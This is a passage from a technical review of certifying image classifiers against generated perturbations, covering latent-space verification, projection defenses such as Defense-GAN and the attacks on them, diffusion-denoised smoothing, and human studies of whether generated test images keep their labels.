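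On sheared digits and foggy CIFAR-10 pictures, the refinement increased the average provable latent radius by roughly 5% to 13%, depending on the networks. On the digits, the average radius reached between 0.118 and 0.157. Wu and colleagues then tested ten kinds of change, each with its own generator, on the first 100 test images that the classifier got right. The table gives the number certified within 20 minutes per image.

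| Data | Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
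| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

An image may go uncertified because the classifier gets it wrong somewhere in the set or because the verifier ran out of time. The networks were small. The digit generators had one hidden layer of 200 or 400 units, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet handle popular classifiers such as ResNet. Wong and Kolter could smooth a 28-layer network because smoothing only requires running it.

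The radii are also small compared with the spread of the latent vectors. A vector of 8 random standard normal numbers has a length of about 2.7, and it falls within 0.5 of the center about 9 times in a million. Unlike Wong and Kolter, Wu and colleagues didn't choose their radii to contain the latent vectors of held-out pairs, so the share of sheared digits near S(x) at a radius of 0.1 is unknown. The ball is centered on the average perturbation rather than the clean image. The training pairs for shear used strengths from 0.2 to 1.0, so none of them showed an unsheared digit. A small ball may then leave out both the clean digit and the strongly sheared ones.

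Wu and colleagues used the same setup to compare training methods. They trained four digit classifiers with standard accuracies between 97.0% and 97.9%, then tried to certify each on 500 digits it classified correctly, for shear at a radius of 0.1. Two of the classifiers had almost the same accuracy on generated shears, 78.7% and 79.5%. But the verifier certified 37.0% of digits for one, which was trained to learn features that stay predictive across datasets, and 73.8% for the other, which was trained against pixel attacks. So accuracy on generated images is a poor guide to robustness over the whole perturbation set. A classifier trained for the expected perturbation did best, with 86.6% of digits certified.

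### Shifts made by a program

Despite its title, the paper by Wu and colleagues uses only shifts produced by a program. Wu and colleagues adapted code that adds standard corruptions to clean images, and drew the corruption strength at random. For shear or brightness, a formula describes the exact set of changed images, and earlier verification work covers geometric changes such as shear directly. A learned generator only approximates that set. Shear is therefore a convenient test for the verifier, but it gives no evidence about changes such as real snow, which have no formula.

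Robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to real ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tests classifiers on shifts that arise from real data. Training methods that helped against synthetic perturbations gave little or no consistent improvement on these shifts. The tests measured accuracy, not certificates, and predate both generators, but they give reason to doubt that a classifier robust to artificial fog will also be robust to real fog.

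Wu and colleagues also rely on Theorem 1 when they write that generative models can provably capture distribution shifts. They take it to cover any pair from a real shift, as long as the loss over the whole population is low. But a low average loss controls most pairs, not every one, and the pairs have to come from the same source as the training data. They concede in their conclusion that the conditions may not hold in practice. They show samples from their own generators but report no measured distances to the perturbed images, so there is no value to put into the transfer inequality.

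Because a generator may capture a shift badly, they want people to help with verification by checking both the shifts the generator has learned and the counterexamples the verifier finds. They compare this to industrial practice, where verification teams keep revising specifications with the engineers who build the product. Their co-author Alexander Robey includes the work as a chapter in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, and repeats the recommendation there. The shear task has become a benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), with the generator fixed in advance, so a competing tool can score well without anyone checking the generated digits.

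Checking generated images won't easily reveal that a kind of weather is missing from S(x). New pairs of photographs would reveal the gap if someone searched S(x) for the closest match to the second photograph in each pair. Wu and colleagues warn that such pairs may be expensive to collect, since they require, for example, the same street view at different times of day. But they think safety-critical uses may justify the expense.

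## Extending a guarantee from generated images to nearby real ones

The transfer inequality requires a margin and a Lipschitz constant, but most latent-space certificates are reported without them. An alternative is to change the classifier so that it replaces each input with the nearest generated image and classifies that image. Fawzi and colleagues prove how much robustness this adds on generated images, and their argument extends to photographs with one more step.

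The in-distribution robustness r_in(x) of a generated image x is the pixel distance to the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently. Its unconstrained robustness r_unc(x) is the distance to the nearest differently labeled image of any kind, so r_unc(x) is never larger than r_in(x).

### A ceiling for every classifier

If the generator is smooth, no classifier can have a large r_in on most generated images. Suppose z follows a standard normal distribution, g has Lipschitz constant L, and the classifier gives no label to more than half of the generated images. Then the share of generated images with r_in at most η is at least

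1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/2L²).

A change of size η = 2L is enough to flip the label of at least 83% of the images. The typical length of z in d dimensions is about √d. If the images have the same typical length and L = 1, then for d = 100 this change is about a fifth of an image's length.

The proof works in latent space, which the classifier divides into one region per label. It extends the set of points outside one region by a distance t. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, this adds the least probability when the set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, compared with other sets of equal probability. With K equally common labels, at least a share K·(Φ(a + t) − Φ(a)) of latent vectors therefore lies within t of a vector with another label, where Φ(a) = 1 − 1/K. The generator stretches distances by at most a factor of L, so the corresponding images are at most Lt apart in pixel space.

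The latent-space part of this argument doesn't require smoothness, so it also limits latent-space certificates. With two equally common labels, half of all random latent vectors lie within about 0.67 of a vector with the other label. With ten, the distance is about 0.36. So however good the classifier is, no verifier can certify latent balls of radius 0.37 around more than half of the random latent vectors. This limit holds only if random latent vectors produce every class, so it doesn't apply to Wong and Kolter's perturbation sets, where the latent vector describes a change to one photograph and the label can stay the same for every such change.

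Fawzi and colleagues trained DCGANs with 100 latent numbers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then compared the ceiling on robustness with the robustness of real classifiers. The table gives robustness as a percentage of the typical length of an image, and a quarter of the generated images are at or below each value shown.

| Data | Classifier | Error rate | Ceiling | r_in | r_unc |
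|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LeNet, 2 layers | 11% | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet trained against attacks | 16.0% | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The last two columns come from an attack algorithm, so the true smallest changes may be smaller. The ceiling is also an estimate, because it uses a smoothness value measured from 100 latent vectors. For the ordinary Wide ResNet, r_in is about 30 times r_unc, so a certificate over generated images alone could be valid far beyond the pixel distance at which ordinary pixel changes break the classifier.

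A slightly higher ceiling still holds when the generator is only approximately right. Let δ̄ be the 1-Wasserstein distance between generated and real images, which is the smallest average distance generated images must move to match the distribution of real ones. The average r_unc over real images is then at most the ceiling on the average plus δ̄, or 0.80L + δ̄ with two equally common labels. An average distance is enough here because the result limits average robustness, but a guarantee for one photograph needs the distance for that photograph.

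### Classifying the nearest generated image

For any classifier f, define the projected classifier

f̃(x) = f(g(z\*)), where z\* minimizes ‖g(z) − x‖.

On generated images f̃ agrees with f, because the nearest generated image to g(z) is g(z) itself. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for f̃, r_unc(x) ≥ r_in(x)/2 at every generated image x. The proof is short:

1. Let x′ be any image with f̃(x′) ≠ f̃(x), and let g(z\*) be the generated image nearest to x′.
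2. Since x is also a generated image, g(z\*) is at least as close to x′ as x is. So ‖x′ − g(z\*)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖.
3. By the triangle inequality, ‖x − g(z\*)‖ ≤ 2‖x′ − x‖.
4. But g(z\*) is a generated image with a different label from x, so it lies at least r_in(x) away. Hence ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ r_in(x)/2.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the range was the horizontal axis and the score was x₁ + 10·x₂ − 0.5. At (1.5, 0), r_in was 1 and r_unc was about 0.1. The projected classifier sets x₂ to zero before scoring, which raises r_unc to 1. It also correctly classifies (1.5, −0.2), which the original classifier got wrong. The guarantee doesn't shrink by a factor of two here because projecting onto a straight line never moves two points further apart. In general, though, the factor is necessary. If a generator could produce only two images, one unit apart and with different labels, the projected classifier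 would change its label at the midpoint, 0.5 from each image.

### From a generated image to a photograph

Fawzi and colleagues prove their result for generated images only. The following extension to photographs is derived here and does not come from their paper. It assumes that

- f(g(z)) is the same for all z within ρ of z₀, which is what a certificate over a latent ball proves;
- ‖g(z) − g(z₀)‖ ≥ c·‖z − z₀‖ for every z and some c > 0, so that distant latent vectors never give nearly identical images;
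- the real image x has g(z₀) as its nearest generated image, at distance δ.

Then f̃ gives the same label to x and to every image x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ < cρ/2 − δ.

To see this, write t for ‖x′ − x‖:

1. The distance from x′ to g(z₀) is at most t + δ.
2. The generated image nearest to x′, call it g(z′), is at least as close. So g(z′) and g(z₀) are at most 2(t + δ) apart.
3. By the second assumption, z′ is within 2(t + δ)/c of z₀. This is less than ρ when t < cρ/2 − δ.
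4. So z′ lies in the certified ball, and f(g(z′)) = f(g(z₀)).

With c = 4 and ρ = 0.5, cρ/2 is 1. A photograph at distance δ = 0.3 from its nearest generated image gets a guaranteed radius of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. In a 64 by 64 color image, that allows every pixel value to change by about 1.6 brightness steps. A photograph at δ = 1.2 gets no guarantee, because 1 − 1.2 is negative.

The second assumption is too strong as written, because no positive c works for every z. Pixel values have a limited range, so the distance between two images is bounded, while latent vectors can be arbitrarily far apart. The proof only needs every latent vector outside the ball to give an image at least cρ away from g(z₀). Even this fails if a vector outside the ball produces g(z₀) again. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate their setting with a generator that wraps a line around a circle, g(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), so that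 z and z + 1 give the same point. A repeated image with the same label doesn't break the guarantee, which only requires that no generated image with another label be closer than cρ to g(z₀), that is, r_in(g(z₀)) ≥ cρ. The guaranteed radius is then r_in(g(z₀))/2 − δ.

Extending a certificate on a latent ball to nearby real images also requires ruling out a differently labeled near-copy of g(z₀) anywhere else in latent space. For a generator as small as the one in the runway experiments, the verifier that Katz and colleagues used to find nearest images might work, but it would not scale to generators of detailed photographs.

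The measured values of r_in allow only a small δ. For a quarter of the generated CIFAR-10 images, the Wide ResNet's r_in was at most 0.59% of the typical image length. If a photograph's nearest generated image is one of these, δ has to be below 0.3% of that length, which is less than one brightness step per pixel value. The typical error in Wong and Kolter's corruption set was 18 steps, even though their generator was given the original photograph.

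The guarantee also covers only f̃, so a user who certifies f and deploys f gains nothing from it. It ensures that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. For example, if the projection removes a pedestrian from the street and δ is small enough, the answer "no pedestrian" is wrong but provably stable.

### Defenses that project onto the range

Researchers proposed projection as a practical defense before this theory was complete. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on unaltered images. For each new input, they ran gradient descent on z from several random starting points and classified the closest generated image they found. They expected ordinary images to lie near the GAN's range and projection to remove an attacker's noise.

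How well this worked depended on how thorough the search was. On MNIST digits, with 100 descent steps, a classifier trained on reconstructed images got 70.4% of unaltered digits right when the search used one starting point and 99.7% when it used 20. More descent steps also helped on unaltered digits, but not always on attacked ones. Under a simple attack, accuracy rose to 93.3% at 400 steps and fell to 90.8% at 1,600, because a longer search starts to reproduce the attacker's noise. The search took about 0.04 to 0.83 seconds per image.

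Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracies between 91.6% and 98.9% on MNIST against attackers who knew the whole system. They credited the search loop, since an attacker using gradients has to backpropagate through 200 steps of descent. That made attacks inconvenient to compute but didn't show that no successful attack existed.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference and got around seven of them, though Defense-GAN only partially. They found errors on the generator's range, where generated digits look almost the same as a test digit but get a different label. Exact projection leaves such an image unchanged, so the classifier still mislabels it. The pixel distance to these images averaged about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for fooling the same classifier without any defense. So even perfect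 projection would have increased the distance needed to fool the classifier only about 1.5 times. This fits Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees the projected classifier a robustness of at least half of r_in but doesn't ensure that r_in is large.

The real Defense-GAN often resisted these images because its search was imprecise and moved them to a different point of the range. Athalye and colleagues still reduced its accuracy to 55% with another attack. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) later reduced it to 3% in a revised version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, with the same limit on the size of the change, and to 5% with the search settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended.

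Jalal and colleagues used a variant of projection that rejects any input for which the search finds no generated image within a distance η. Suppose the classifier accepts two inputs that are ε apart. Then the generated images it uses for them are at most 2η + ε apart, whichever images the search returned. This removes the need for exact projection. Applied to the extension above (again a step derived here), it means that for every x′ within

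cρ − δ − η

of x, the classifier either rejects x′ or returns the certified label. With cρ = 2, δ = 0.3 and η = 0.5, the radius is 1.2. It is larger than the earlier 0.7 because rejection now counts as an acceptable outcome, and an attacker may be able to force one.

On its own, this variant also failed. Jalal and colleagues searched for pairs of latent vectors whose images are close together but get different labels, and report that the search reduced its accuracy to 0%. They then trained the classifier on these pairs so that it would learn to treat them alike, which in this report's terms was an attempt to raise r_in. Alternating this with ordinary training against pixel attacks gave an MNIST classifier that got 96.3% of digits right under attacks of size 1.5, compared with 91.9% for the best earlier method they tested. At size 2.5 it got 95.2% right, while the two earlier methods got 76.1%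 and 69.6%. These figures come from attacks on real test digits, so they are upper estimates of the true robustness.

Jalal and colleagues argue that if the range is close to the data, removing errors on the range is enough to remove errors near real images, by the triangle inequality. This holds for a classifier that first projects its input onto the range, but not for one that receives the raw image. In the two-pixel example, f gives (1.5, 0) and (1.5, −0.2) different labels, yet both have the same nearest generated image, so no pair on the range near them reveals the problem. The ordinary pixel attacks in the training probably removed some of the errors near real images. Jalal and colleagues name the need for a good generator as the main limitation. With a poor one, η has to be large, and training forces the classifier to give matching outputs for pairs of images that are too far apart.

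### Denoising real images instead

Projection asks a lot of the generator, while randomized smoothing can use a generative model without assuming anything about it. *Denoised Smoothing*, a 2020 paper, put a specially trained noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier and smoothed the two together. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) reports that this raised the share of ImageNet pictures that a standard classifier got provably right, for pixel changes smaller than about 0.5, from 4% to 33%. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special network with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. The procedure is:

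1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the pixels of the input.
2. Find the matching noise level in the diffusion model. The model learned from images of the form √α·x plus noise of variance 1 − α, so the match is the α with (1 − α)/α = σ². For σ = 0.5, α is 0.8. Multiply the noisy image by √α.
3. Let the model estimate the clean image in a single step, and classify the result with an ordinary classifier.
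4. Repeat with fresh noise many times, take the majority vote, and compute the certified radius from the vote shares in the usual way.

The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier, so it also covers the denoiser and classifier combined. Smoothing adds noise to the pixels of the actual input, so the certificate covers a ball of pixel changes around that input. The guarantee therefore holds for any image, including one unlike any in the diffusion model's training data.

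A poor generative model reduces accuracy. Suppose the denoiser handles a kind of image well and 99% of the votes go to the right label. With two classes and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If the denoiser garbles some of the noisy copies and the share falls to 80%, the radius shrinks to 0.42. If it turns most dining tables into beds, the vote will be "bed", and the certificate for "bed" will be valid but useless. Testing reveals this failure, because certified accuracy is the share of real test images that get the right label with a large enough radius, so every such table counts as an error. A latent-space certificate has no comparable check, because the verifier never runs the classifier on a photograph.

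The ImageNet results cover 1,000 randomly chosen test pictures. The table compares them with the best earlier result at each radius.

| Radius | Diffusion denoiser | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 13.1% | 23.4% |

Carlini and colleagues describe their method as ahead of earlier ones up to a radius of 2, but in their own figures an earlier method was slightly better from 1.5 on. Their models were also trained on extra data, unlike the earlier methods in the comparison. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 82.8% at the setting used for a radius of 0.5, while the classifier alone reaches 88.6%. The method is also slow, taking about two minutes to produce the 100,000 votes for one small CIFAR-10 picture at the reported speed of 825 pictures per second.

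Running the diffusion model through its usual many steps generates better-looking pictures from scratch, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did worse on images denoised that way. They suspect that each extra step destroys information about the original, and that the denoiser does part of the classification when it fills in the picture. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that extra denoising steps add noise and hence variance. It also found that taking five votes instead of one for each noisy copy raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

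Other work tries to recover the accuracy lost to the denoiser. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) attributes such a system's certified robustness to the classifier's average accuracy on denoised images, which differ somewhat from the photographs it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle this difference and reports significantly better certified results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of denoising to limit the accuracy lost to smoothing in classifiers that learn from a handful of examples, some of which an attacker may have altered.

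Like other proofs over pixel balls, these guarantees don't reach changes as large as snow on a sign or a turned head.

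## Whether latent distance matches change in meaning

A latent neighborhood can include changes as large as a turned head, but a user who is told that a classifier is certified to latent radius 0.5 also needs to know what kind of change that radius allows and how large it can be. Ordinary generator training does not determine either. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, by Yuan, Wang and Su, introduces GCert, a method that tries to determine both by retraining the generator so that each kind of change has its own direction in latent space.

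### One direction for each change

GCert defines a changed image as

x′ = g(z + t·s), with 0 ≤ t ≤ T,

where z is the latent vector of the starting image, s is a direction of length 1 that represents one change, such as opening the eyes, and t is the extent of the change. The latent neighborhood is the straight segment from z to z + T·s. In the head-turning proofs, the segment ran between the latent vectors of two portraits. Yuan and colleagues object that the person's gender may also change somewhere along such a path.

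They impose two conditions. Independence requires that moving along s changes only the intended property. Continuity requires that the property changes gradually, so that if the far end of the segment shows the image rotated by 30 degrees, the segment contains every smaller rotation and nothing else. Their formal version of continuity asks for a constant C such that, for all z and z′,

(1/C)·‖z − z′‖ ≤ d(g(z), g(z′)) ≤ C·‖z − z′‖,

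where d is the difference in meaning between two images.

GCert finds the directions for a given z as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian J of the generator at z, a matrix that lists how fast each pixel value changes with each latent number. A small step Δz changes the image by about J·Δz.
2. Split the matrix JᵀJ into a low-rank part and a noise part.
3. Take the singular vectors of the low-rank part. If its rank is r, the first r vectors are directions that change the image. The others leave it almost unchanged.

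To change only the eyes, the method takes a direction that changes the eyes and projects it onto the directions that leave the rest of the face unchanged. A generator trained on large face portraits had about 35 usable directions, while one trained on the small CIFAR-10 pictures had between two and four.

Yuan and colleagues treat these directions as independent because they are at right angles to each other, but the Jacobian describes the generator only close to z. Suppose the first latent number, a, sets the angle of the head, and the length of the hair is b + a², where b is the second latent number. At a = 0, the Jacobian shows no link between a and hair length, so GCert would accept a as a direction that only turns the head. Moving a from 0 to 0.1 lengthens the hair by only 0.01, but moving it to 1 lengthens the hair by 1.

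Continuity comes from an extra term in the training loss. Each training step draws two latent vectors z₀ and z₁, picks a point z_λ that lies a fraction λ of the way from the first to the second, and adds the penalty

‖g(z_λ) − λ·g(z₁) − (1 − λ)·g(z₀)‖.

(The published formula has one sign reversed. This must be a misprint, because the penalty at λ = 0 would then be twice the size of the image g(z₀) when it should be zero.)

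The penalty discourages sudden jumps, but it also pulls the image at the midpoint of a segment toward the pixel average of the images at its two ends. For two head poses, that average is the double exposure that made the convex verifiers fail. Only the original training loss, which GCert keeps, pushes the generator back toward realistic faces.

The left half of the continuity condition requires different latent vectors to give different images. The penalty cannot enforce this, because it would be zero for a generator that produced the same image for every z. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes a positive lower bound on the Jacobian without deriving one. To make local changes such as opening the eyes, GCert also needs directions that leave the image almost unchanged, and these directions conflict with the left half of the condition.

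Yuan and colleagues estimated C from 10,000 inputs and got values between 2 and 5, depending on the dataset. If C is 5, one unit of latent distance can change the meaning by 0.2 to 5 units, a 25-fold range. They describe d as an implicit measure and give no formula for it, so it is unclear what those units are.

### Which images "all mutated inputs" includes

Yuan and colleagues call a segment sound if it misses no mutated input, and complete if it contains only mutated inputs. Their Lemma 1 states that a certification run through the generator is sound if and only if both the verifier and the segment are sound, and likewise for completeness. Existing verifiers can meet the conditions on the verifier, since conservative ones never drop an image on the way through the network and exact ones never add any. They argue that the segment is sound because, if it missed a mutated image, two different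 latent vectors would have to produce the same image, which continuity rules out.

This contradiction arises only if the missed image has a latent vector. A real foggy photograph outside the generator's range has none, so the segment can miss it without contradiction. GCert defines a mutated image as an output of the generator, so "all mutated inputs" means all images that the generator makes along s, up to the extent T. The segment contains all of these by definition.

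Yuan and colleagues say that GCert cannot certify changes that the generator never saw in training. For example, if a generator is trained only on faces with closed eyes, an attacker could get around it by using faces with open eyes. They regard this as outside the scope of any certification tool and advise users to fine-tune the generator on the images that concern them, which helps with changes the user has thought of.

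Rotation, shifting and scaling have formulas against which the segment can be checked. Yuan and colleagues drew the smallest rectangle around each generated digit and measured its position, angle and size. In 10,000 checks, no image between two ends differed from either end in these measurements by more than the ends differed from each other. This is evidence that the segment contains no excess rotations, but a generator that jumped from 0 to 30 degrees halfway along would also pass. They did not compare the generated digits pixel by pixel with properly rotated ones, because different programs fill in the pixels of a rotated picture differently.

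Yuan and colleagues compared GCert with DeepG, an earlier tool that computes a range for each pixel guaranteed to contain its value under every rotation up to a limit. For rotations up to 30 degrees, the average range was 0.120 wide with DeepG and 0.075 with GCert, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the difference to DeepG's ranges being wider than necessary. GCert's ranges might also be narrower because its generator leaves out some rotated digits. One could test this by rotating each digit through many angles and counting the pixels that fall outside GCert's ranges.

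### What GCert certified

The table gives results from three tasks, each with a different verifier.

| Network | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 3 fully connected layers | Rotation | Label constant up to 41.1° on average |
| Digit classifier, 6 layers, trained on altered digits | Rotation | Label constant up to 90.0° on average |
| Face matcher | Head orientation | Answer constant on 97.6% to 100% of the segment |
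| Face matcher | Hair color | 95.0% to 98.1% |
| Face matcher | Nose size | 90.3% to 95.2% |
| Face matcher | Eyes closed, or glasses added | 60.3% to 69.7% |
| Steering network | Light, medium, heavy rain | 97.5%, 80.3%, 70.9% of images proved |
| Steering network | Light, medium, heavy fog | 96.2%, 75.2%, 61.7% of images proved |

The digit results are exact and cover 100 test images, at one to four seconds per image. The face matcher decides whether two portraits show the same person, and the team changed one portrait in each of 100 pairs. The steering results cover dashcam pictures of 256 by 128 pixels. The verifier is conservative on these pictures, so when it can't certify one, the cause may be a real failure or only a loose bound.

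Exact verification over a region of inputs can take time that grows exponentially with the width of the network. Over a segment, the time grows only as a power of the width if the number of layers is fixed, though including the generator roughly doubles that number. But each proof covers only one change at a time, so proofs for the orientation segment and the eye segment don't cover a face that is slightly turned and has slightly narrowed eyes.

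The weather generators learned from two sets of photographs, such as sunny scenes and rainy ones, that didn't need to show the same streets. This makes the data easy to collect, but there is no real photograph of the same scene in the other weather to compare with the output. "Medium" fog is a setting of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Yuan and colleagues don't relate that scale to visibility on a real road.

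### Counting changed attributes

One can count how many named attributes of the image change instead of attaching a meaning to each direction. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) certify the same classifiers with both a radius in latent space and a number of attribute flips.

They compare a standard image classifier with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of attributes, called concepts, and then chooses the class from that list. Both use a ResNet-50 network. StyleGAN generates the images for CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and BigGAN generates those for RIVAL-10, which has ten everyday classes. Partway through each generator, a small added network converts the signal into a list of concepts and back, with 15 concepts for the birds and 18 for RIVAL-10. Each concept is stored as two numbers, one for "present" and one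 for "absent". Swapping them flips the concept, and the rest of the generator produces the altered image.

The latent certificate is ordinary randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise on z. For the concept certificate, each noisy copy flips every concept independently with probability ρ, and the classifier again takes a majority vote. Suppose ρ is 0.1, there are two classes, and an adversary flips one concept:

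1. In 90% of the noisy copies, the noise leaves that concept alone. In the worst case for the proof, the winning class gets all its votes from these copies first.
2. After the adversary's flip, the copies that made up 90% of the vote make up only 10%, and those that made up 10% now make up 90%.
3. If the winner had a 95% share, 90 points shrink to 10, and the remaining 5 points grow ninefold to 45. The winner still has at least 55%, so the vote is safe.
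4. If the winner had only 90%, its share could fall to 10%, and the proof fails.

The break-even share is about 94.4%. For more flips, the same calculation gives the largest number of flips that cannot change the vote.

Zhang and colleagues test only generated images on which the two classifiers agree, and they treat the shared answer as correct. No person labels these images, so a mistake that both classifiers make counts as correct. Images on which they disagree probably lie closer to a class boundary, and leaving them out makes both classifiers look more stable than they would on a random sample.

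The table gives the average certified radius for noise σ = 0.30 on the latent vector and the average certified number of flips for ρ = 0.20. Two of the tasks add five classes to RIVAL-10, either similar or dissimilar to the original ten.

| Task | Latent radius, standard | Latent radius, bottleneck | Flips, standard | Flips, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
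| RIVAL-10 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| RIVAL-10 and 5 similar classes | 0.702 | 0.696 | 2.48 | 2.51 |
| RIVAL-10 and 5 dissimilar classes | 0.722 | 0.728 | 2.83 | 2.80 |

In the last two rows, the two measures rank the classifiers in opposite order. With similar classes added, the standard classifier has the larger latent radius, but the bottleneck model withstands more flips. With dissimilar classes added, the bottleneck model has the larger radius and the standard classifier withstands more flips. These gaps are about the size of the variation between random subsets of images, or smaller, so they are weak evidence that the rankings differ. On the original RIVAL-10, the latent radii are close to the maximum that 1,000 votes can certify and can't distinguish the classifiers, while the flip counts slightly favor the bottleneck model.

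Attacks on the bird classifiers gave a clearer disagreement. After latent attacks of size 0.01, the standard classifier kept its answer on 29.5% of images and the bottleneck model on 37.5%. After attacks of the same nominal size on the concept layer, the figures were 72% and 60.5%. So the bottleneck model was the more stable of the two in one space and the less stable in the other. (The attack size probably limits each latent number separately. Otherwise most of the successful attacks on the smoothed classifiers would fall inside balls that the certificates cover.)

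### What a radius of 0.128 allows

With σ = 0.10 and vote shares of pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified latent radius is

R = (0.10/2)·(1.2816 + 1.2816) ≈ 0.128.

The formula does not include the generator, so any generator and classifier with these vote shares get the same radius, however much the image changes within it. If the generator has Lipschitz constant 1, the image moves by at most 0.128 in pixel distance. Spread evenly over a 64 by 64 color image, that is less than a third of a brightness step per pixel value. If the constant is 100, the limit is 12.8, or about 29 steps per value. The typical length of the noise also grows with the number of latent dimensions. With 512 dimensions and σ = 0.10, it is 2.3, so the certified ball extends only about an eighteenth as far as the noise used to produce the certificate.

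Zhang and colleagues measured how many concepts a latent perturbation flips. They describe the perturbation size as a limit on total length, but it is probably the standard deviation of the noise added to each latent number, because the results closely match those for Gaussian noise with that standard deviation. At size 0.1, a perturbation flipped an average of 0.79 concepts out of 15 for the birds and 0.67 out of 18 for RIVAL-10. At that size, the standard classifier changed its answer on 42.2% of the bird images and none of the RIVAL-10 images. At size 0.8, the average rose to 4.1 concepts for the birds and 8.4 for RIVAL-10, so the ratio between the two generators also changes with perturbation size. Small networks attached to the concept layer detected the flips, so a person might not see every flip they recorded.

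A number of flips is easier to interpret than a radius, but it weights all concepts equally. Flipping a bird's wing color may turn it into another species, but flipping the background color would not. On the birds, a single random flip changed the standard classifier's answer 42.7% of the time, and almost no image was certified against even one flip. Some of those changed answers may be correct, because the picture may now show a different species. Zhang and colleagues have no labels for the altered images, so they can't tell these cases from mistakes. They also caution that results may differ for real inputs that the generator doesn't produce.

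### Whether latent neighbors keep their label

Software testers face the same problem. Their tools alter an input until a classifier changes its answer, then report the altered input as a fault, on the assumption that the correct label has not changed. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 people check this assumption for five such tools. Two people judged each image, and the study dropped images on which they disagreed.

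Two of the tools work inside a generative model. One of them, Sinvad, adds random values to single latent numbers. When it started from handwritten fives, the judges accepted all of its images as digits, but only 58% were still fives. When it started from fives in photographed house numbers, the judges accepted 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of those were still fives. The other tool alters the output of the generator's early layers. It kept the label in 54% of the accepted images for handwritten digits and 46% for house numbers. A tool that adds slight noise to the pixels kept the label in 99% of the handwritten digits but only 50% of the house numbers.

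Riccio and Tonella also ran two automatic checks, both based on autoencoders trained on the same data as the classifier. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers. A realism check can't detect that a 5 has turned into a 1, because the 1 looks realistic.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with newer generators and 364 human judges. It ran the same search through a variational autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model. The table shows the share of accepted images that kept their label when the search started with the larger of two step sizes.

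| Images | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 73 | 42 of 67 | 12 of 35 |
| House numbers | 8 of 26 | 15 of 30 | 4 of 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 22 | 37 of 54 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 71 | 46 of 82 |
| Pizzas | 15 of 20 | 44 of 86 | 63 of 73 |

Overall, 363 of 687 images (53%) kept their label. Fewer than half of the GAN images did, even though the GANs were conditional and took the class as a separate input that the search never changed. Starting with steps ten times smaller did not reliably help. For the diffusion model, this raised the share from 18% to 58% on house numbers and lowered it from 69% to 62% on CIFAR-10. But the search doubles its step whenever it gets stuck, so the starting step is a poor indicator of how far the final image is from the first, and the study doesn't report that distance.

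Neither study shows how often a random latent neighbor changes class, because people judged only the images on which the classifier's answer had changed. Suppose 990 of 1,000 neighbors of a five are still fives and the other ten are sixes. If the classifier misclassifies ten of the fives and labels all the sixes correctly, its answer changes on 20 images. Half of those 20 are still fives, compared with 99% of all the neighbors.

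For a certificate, though, the relevant images are those on which the classifier's answer changes. When an exact verifier finds that a property fails, it returns a latent vector that produces such an image. If the same shares held for these counterexamples, about half of the recognizable ones would be the classifier's mistakes, and the rest would be correct answers to a picture whose class had changed. The shares may not hold in the small regions that verifiers handle, where the pictured class should change less often.

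### Too much in the ball, or too little

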